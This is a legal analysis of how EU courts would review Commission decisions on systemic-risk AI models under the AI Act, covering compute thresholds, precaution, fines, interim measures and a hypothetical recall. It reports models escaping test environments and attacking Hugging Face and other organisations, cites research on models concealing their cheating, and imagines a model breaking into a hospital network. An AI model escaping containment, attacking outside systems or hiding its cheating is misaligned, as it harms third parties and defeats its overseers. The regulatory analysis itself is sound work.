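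Both judgments have been appealed, and the Court of Justice does not appear to have decided any of the appeals. The six grounds of Zalando's appeal (C-724/25 P), as listed in MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026), do not include the proportionality of the threshold. Tar (2026), in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, reported that Amazon had appealed. The Commission has also appealed in the Amazon case (C-47/26 P), arguing that the General Court should not have admitted the indirect challenge, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026).

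Before the General Court, the Commission accepted that a company could challenge the threshold indirectly, but said that Amazon was really challenging the duties attached to it. If the Court of Justice accepts that argument in the Commission's appeal, an AI provider contesting a designation might have to wait for a later case to challenge the duties.

### A challenge to the 10^25 threshold

A provider challenging the AI Act's compute threshold would first object that compute is a poor proxy for risk. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less training compute, and a small model can gain some of a large model's abilities by learning from its outputs. Training compute also does not reflect a provider's safeguards or who uses the model.

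The comparison with platforms is imperfect, which helps the provider. User numbers directly measure how many people a platform could expose to harm. The blog EU Law Analysis (2026) describes the threshold in *Amazon* as a way of sorting platforms by scale. Compute does not measure a model's reach. It is evidence of capability, which is evidence of risk, but a model trained with more compute may not be more capable, and a more capable model may not pose more risk.

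A challenge based on *Spain v Council* looks more promising than a general complaint about proxies. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no rules on general-purpose models, so the impact assessment published with it did not examine a compute threshold. The threshold of 10^25 emerged during the final negotiations in 2023. A provider could ask the Parliament and the Council to show which facts led them to choose it rather than 10^24 or 10^26.

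Parliament and the Council would probably have enough evidence to defend the AI Act's compute threshold. In *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (C-482/17, 2019), a case on firearms, the Court of Justice accepted that the legislature may in some circumstances act without an impact assessment if it has sufficient information from other sources. The AI Act's recitals describe compute as one relevant approximation of capability and call the number an initial threshold. It roughly separated the most advanced models of 2023 from the rest. A legislature that has to set a threshold can rarely prove that one number is better than others close to it, and the courts do not normally expect it to.

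The threshold is also less strict than the one the General Court upheld. Amazon complained that the Digital Services Act lacked a simple presumption, whereas the AI Act has one, which a provider can try to rebut. The legislature also did not rely on compute alone, since the Commission can designate models below the threshold using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. A provider can estimate compute before the model is finished, without waiting for Commission tests, which is a practical advantage under the reasoning in *Zalando*.

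The option to rebut the presumption is a weaker defence of the threshold if the Commission almost never accepts a rebuttal. Preparing one takes time and money, and the provider has the burden of persuading the Commission. Repeated refusals would be a reason to challenge those decisions, but they would not make the threshold itself manifestly inappropriate.

The threshold's age is a more serious problem. Developers now train their leading models with far more compute than in 2023, so the threshold covers a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier. This does not make the original choice unlawful. In *Jippes* (C-189/01, 2001), a case about the EU's policy of not vaccinating animals against foot-and-mouth disease, the Court of Justice held that an act's legality cannot depend on hindsight about how well it worked.

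The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. This duty supports the threshold's validity, but it also gives providers an argument if the Commission does nothing for years. In *Agrarproduktion Staebelow* (C-504/04, 2006), on the slaughter of cattle because of mad cow disease, the Court of Justice said that the institutions must ensure that rules are adapted when new information shows that milder measures would contain the risk. A provider whose model is just above 10^25 could rely on this, although the Commission would have discretion over when and how far to change the threshold.

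Such a provider might do better to dispute how the Commission counts training compute. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the supervisory fees the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok under the Digital Services Act. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's digest, the Commission had set its method for counting users in the individual fee decisions when it should have done so by delegated act. The Commission's advice on estimating training compute is in non-binding guidelines. The analogy is uncertain, because the AI Act does not link the threshold to a delegated act on counting methods as clearly as the Digital Services Act does for user numbers. In *Zalando*, moreover, the lack of a delegated act on counting did not invalidate the user threshold.

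The 10^25 threshold would therefore probably survive a proportionality challenge. Even if a provider defeated it, the Act would still place models with high-impact capabilities in the stricter tier, and the Commission could still designate the provider's model after assessing what it can do.

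## How the tests would apply to models with systemic risk

Most court cases about systemic-risk models will probably concern Commission decisions about individual models. Borrowing from *Pfizer*, the Commission can argue that the courts should look only for a manifest error in such decisions, because assessing systemic risk is technically complex, the AI Act gives the task to the Commission, and the precautionary principle lets it act before the science is certain. This argument is untested for AI models, and some parts of it are stronger than others.

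### What counts as a systemic risk

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a risk is systemic only if it is "specific to" a general-purpose model's high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

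Assessing what a model can do and how likely it is to cause harm is the kind of technical work that courts leave to regulators. The concept of systemic risk is vague. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that it serves as a proxy for uncertainty about these models and cannot be measured rigorously. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, contrast it with finance, where systemic risk means one failure sets off others until the whole system is in danger. They see no reason why large-scale manipulation or discrimination should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models.

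A vague definition gives the Commission more room for judgment, but the courts decide for themselves what the words mean. A provider could argue that biased hiring advice is not "specific to" high-impact capabilities because weaker models give it too, or that an ageing model no longer matches the most advanced ones. The court would decide what "specific" means and which date to use for the comparison, without deferring to the Commission.

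The Act clearly gives the assessment to the Commission, although providers must first assess their own models under Article 55. Carey objects that this lets private companies decide much of what systemic risk means. The requirement also means that the Commission has to address the provider's assessment in court.

A more serious difference from *Pfizer* is that the AI Office can test a model itself, whereas the Council had an opinion from an outside scientific committee. Tests by officials alone would be hard to reconcile with the requirement of independent expertise, but the Commission can avoid this problem by appointing outside experts. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it must then consider any ownership or management the experts share with providers, and any contracts between them over at least the previous twelve months.

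### Precaution and threats to democracy

The AI Act does not appear to mention the precautionary principle by name. The Commission could still rely on it, because in *Artegodan* (T-74/00, 2002) the Court of First Instance treated it as a general principle of EU law covering public health, safety and the environment. The risk that a model could help with biological weapons or with attacks on hospital networks would easily fall under public health and safety.

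The precautionary principle less clearly covers risks to democracy or fundamental rights. Article 1 of the Act lists both alongside health and safety, and nobody can undo the damage to an election. But the principle deals with gaps in scientific knowledge. Carey points out that threats to democracy are diffuse and hard to quantify, and a dispute about whether a chatbot's political answers are manipulative is partly about values. Restricting a model that people use to write and find information also limits their freedom of expression. The courts review serious interference with fundamental rights more strictly, as the Court of Justice did in *Digital Rights Ireland* (C-293/12, 2014) when it struck down EU rules on storing phone and internet records. The Commission would therefore be safer relying on health or safety where it can.

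Even if the Commission lost the argument about precaution, the courts would still defer to it to some extent. In *Microsoft v Commission* (T-201/04, 2007), a competition case, the court limited its review of complex technical assessments even though precaution played no part. But losing the argument would make it harder for the Commission to justify acting on incomplete evidence.

### "Serious and substantiated concern"

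Under Article 93(1)(b), the Commission may request mitigation measures if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". A provider will argue that this is a higher standard than the one in *Pfizer*, which required only that the available scientific data adequately support the finding of a risk.

The difference in the strength of evidence required is probably small, because "substantiated" is close to the *Pfizer* wording and a "concern" is less than a finding that the risk exists. The procedural difference matters more. The concern must come from an evaluation under Article 92, so the Commission could not rely only on studies of similar models, whereas the Council relied on studies of similar antibiotics in *Alpharma*.

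The words "serious and substantiated concern" do not appear in Article 93(1)(c), which covers restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. Read literally, the Act makes it easier to recall a model than to request a new safeguard. A court would probably not accept that result, and could require comparable evidence for a recall under the general condition that every measure must be "necessary and appropriate". Article 93(1)(a) lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, but not with Article 55, which contains the duties specific to systemic-risk models. To enforce those duties, the Commission would have to rely on (b) or (c), or impose a fine.

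### Unsettled science

In *Pfizer* the answer was uncertain, but scientists had established ways of testing bacteria for resistance. Model evaluation is a younger field, and its results depend on how much time and which tools testers give a model, and how skilfully they prompt it. Testers can also read the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is unreliable evidence. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, cites research in which models mostly disclosed their cheating less than 20% of the time.

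The lack of an accepted method for testing models helps both sides. The court has no standard test to compare with the Commission's, and *Pfizer* does not require scientific consensus. But a provider can easily name something the testers left out, as the manufacturers did in the titanium dioxide case. The Commission can best protect itself by recording which version of the model it tested, which tools and safeguards it used, and why it chose them.

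The Act's scientific panel, which the European Commission says has 60 independent experts, could supply some of the missing authority. It advises on evaluation methods and can alert the AI Office to risks. Its advice is not binding, but a court would probably expect the Commission to respond to it as thoroughly as *Pfizer* requires.

### Is a protein model "general-purpose"?

ESM3 is a family of AI models that design proteins. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, though they call their ratings subjective. They would like the stricter duties to apply to it, but conclude that the Act does not currently regulate it in a meaningful way.

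The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, but only if the model is general-purpose. A general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 predicts protein structures, generates new sequences and describes what proteins do, all within biology. According to Qureshi and colleagues, a recital treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, as general, and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences among the types of input and output the Commission may consider. Another recital lists text, audio, images and video as examples of what such models can generate. Under the Commission's guidelines, the signs of a general-purpose model are more than 10^23 operations of training compute and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text.

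Whether generality within one science is enough is a question of law, so if the Commission designated ESM3, the court would interpret the definition itself. The danger of biological weapons would not entitle the Commission to a wider definition. The provider probably has the better argument, that such generality is not enough, because the reference to biological sequences makes sense for models that handle both sequences and text. If the court rejected that argument, it would defer to the Commission on how many distinct tasks ESM3 performs competently.

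The compute figure is a question of fact, and the published one needs correcting. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 operations to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens (the units of data a model processes). A common estimate multiplies six by the parameters and the tokens, which gives only about 6.5 × 10^21. For the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, it gives about 4.5 × 10^23, so the published figure almost certainly belongs to that version. The small version, which anyone can download, would then fall below even the guidelines' 10^23 threshold. An error like this could be enough for a court to annul a designation.

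### Models that escape during testing

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

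The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market, that is, first made available in the EU. Küsters concludes that the OpenAI incident probably falls outside the duty to report serious incidents. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might itself count as placing a model on the market. Recital 97 gives this some support, because it exempts certain purely internal uses but adds that systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to the obligations that apply to them. However, the same recital excludes models used only for research before release, and a recital cannot override the Act's articles.

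The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exception fits the escapes poorly because the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system to gather data, and nobody planned the escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said the Act would need updating if the exemption went that far.

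The Commission has a better case if a company later released the same model or was already using it to run its services. The provider then had to assess the model's risks, and the escape was obvious evidence of them. If the model never left research, the exemption probably applies. The court would decide without deference whether it does. If the Act applied, the court would defer to the Commission only on technical matters, such as whether the company's containment was adequate.

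### Classification and access

A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that, "exceptionally", the model presents no systemic risk. The closest precedent for rejecting such an argument is *ByteDance v Commission* (T-1077/23, 2024). The Commission had designated ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act because it exceeded thresholds for size and users. ByteDance argued that its market value came mainly from China and that TikTok was a challenger to larger companies. The General Court dismissed the case, noting that TikTok had quickly reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram. ByteDance has appealed.

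Under the Digital Markets Act, a company's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The AI Act omits that word, so a provider could argue that the standard is lower. But Article 52 requires the provider to show that the model presents no systemic risk, which may be harder than raising serious doubt. The absence of risk must also be due to the model's "specific characteristics". Whether those include safeguards the provider could later remove is a question of law.

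For a model below the threshold, the Commission must show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of high-impact models. The court would check that the Commission considered the Act's criteria and used accurate figures, but not how it weighed them.

A demand for access to a model raises more legal questions. The AI Office must first consult the board of national representatives. It can demand access to check compliance only if the information it already has is insufficient. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. Under the implementing regulation, access can extend to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the Commission can make the provider switch off logs of what the testers do. A provider could reasonably ask why ordinary access through an interface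 would not be enough. If the Commission later relies on tests that the provider could not log, it will have to disclose enough for the provider to contest them.

### Fines

The EU courts have unlimited jurisdiction over fines under Article 101, so they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine based on their own judgment. Once a provider's worldwide annual turnover exceeds EUR 500 million, the cap on a fine is 3% of that turnover. For example, a provider with a turnover of EUR 20 billion would face a cap of EUR 600 million. Suppose the Commission fined it EUR 300 million for failing to assess a risk and for giving misleading information. If the court found the second infringement unproven, it could annul that finding and reduce the fine to EUR 200 million. It could also leave the fine at EUR 300 million or raise it towards the cap.

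In *Chalkor v Commission* (C-386/10 P, 2011), a company in a copper tube cartel complained that the courts deferred too much to the Commission. The Court of Justice held that judges cannot use the Commission's discretion as a reason not to examine the law and the facts in depth, although the company must raise the arguments and support them with evidence. *Galp Energía España v Commission* (C-603/13 P, 2016) confirmed that the courts' unlimited jurisdiction, which lets them substitute a new figure, covers only the amount of the fine and not the infringement itself.

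A provider can still rely on *Chalkor* to contest the infringement. In competition cases the Commission must prove the infringement, and the company gets the benefit of the doubt. If the courts carry this over to the AI Act, a substantiated concern could justify a request for mitigation but not a fine for inadequate risk assessment. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to prove that the provider broke the Act intentionally or negligently.

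### Interim measures by the Commission

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order urgent interim measures before it opens fining proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

It is doubtful whether the AI Act authorises interim measures. The European Commission adopted the implementing regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which allow it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings. Neither mentions interim measures. In *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10, 2012), on surveillance of sea borders, the Court of Justice held that implementing rules cannot make political choices reserved to the legislature, particularly where they seriously affect fundamental rights. When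 the legislature gave the Commission such a power in the Digital Services Act, it did so expressly, in Article 70.

The Commission's best reply is *Camera Care v Commission* (792/79 R, 1980). In that case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation did not say so, because its final decisions might otherwise come too late. The Commission could likewise argue that Article 5(3) protects its power to restrict a model under Article 93. But it tied the measure to fining proceedings, and a fine would still be effective if the model stayed on sale in the meantime. The provider therefore seems to have the better argument. It could challenge an interim order on the ground that Article 5(3) is unlawful, and the court would show no deference on that point. If the provider won, the Commission could still restrict the model under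 Article 93.

### Suspension by the court

A provider can also ask the court to suspend a measure until judgment. It must show that its case is arguable and that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. The court then weighs the interests on both sides.

In 1999, Pfizer asked the Court of First Instance to suspend the EU's ban on virginiamycin and lost. According to the court's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999), its president accepted that the dispute about precaution needed thorough examination, but required Pfizer to show that the ban could endanger its existence or irremediably affect its market share. Pfizer could still sell virginiamycin outside the EU and had not proved that its Belgian factory would close, and the institutions were due to re-examine the ban. The president also found that public health in any case outweighed Pfizer's economic interests.

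A large AI company would face the same difficulty, because it could keep selling the model elsewhere. But it could argue that competitors' models may replace its own within months, so a judgment two years later would be worthless. A small European company with only one model would have a better case.

A demand for model weights could cause irreparable harm, because a leak cannot be undone, but the court may still refuse to suspend it. In 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm from publishing an archive of its advertisements, but refused a suspension because the aims of the Digital Services Act outweighed Amazon's interests (C-639/23 P(R)).

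### A hypothetical recall

In a hypothetical case, a provider offers a systemic-risk model to EU customers from its own servers. Two independent experts appointed by the Commission test the current version. In 60 of 200 attempts, the model breaks into a copy of a hospital network without human help, despite its safeguards. The provider offers to limit the model to customers whose identity it has checked. The scientific panel advises against a recall because the experts gave the model more computing power than most criminals could afford.

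The Commission recalls the model anyway. In its decision it cites the experts' calculation that a successful attack costs EUR 4,000 in computing and evidence that criminals got past identity checks on an earlier model. Before deciding, it gave the provider the test logs and fifteen working days to comment.

The implementing regulation's rules on access to the file cover fining proceedings, so they do not apply directly to a recall. The provider would instead rely on Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 94 of the AI Act also gives the provider the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation, including at least ten working days to respond unless the matter is urgent.

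A court would probably uphold this recall because the Commission used independent evidence, answered the panel on the point in dispute and explained why identity checks would not work. The table changes one fact at a time.

| Changed fact | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The experts tested an older version, and the Commission ignored the provider's evidence of new safeguards | Annulled, because the Commission left out a factor that could change the result |
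| The Commission dismissed the panel's opinion merely because it was advisory | Annulled, because the Commission gave no scientific answer |
| The judges find the panel's view of criminals' budgets more convincing | Upheld, because the court may not substitute its own assessment |
| AI Office staff ran the tests, with no independent evidence | Probably annulled |
| The decision mentions only "serious concerns", and the Commission first explains the tests in court | Annulled for lack of reasons |
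| The Commission withheld logs showing that a faulty setup caused most of the break-ins | Annulled, because the provider could have used them in its defence |
| The Commission withheld logs that could not have helped the provider | Probably upheld |
| The decision is silent on the offer of identity checks | Probably annulled, because the Commission did not consider a milder measure |
| An attack is under way, and the Commission hears the provider only afterwards | Probably upheld |
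| A study published after the recall casts doubt on the tests | Upheld, though the provider could ask the Commission to reconsider |

The result is harder to predict if anyone can download the model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models in the European market, which seems to conflict with Article 93(1)(c). He also said that a restriction might not matter if the model remained available on the internet. A provider could use this to argue that a recall is manifestly inappropriate, since law-abiding customers would lose the model while criminals kept their copies. The Commission would have to show that a recall still reduced the risk, for instance by ending updates and commercial hosting.
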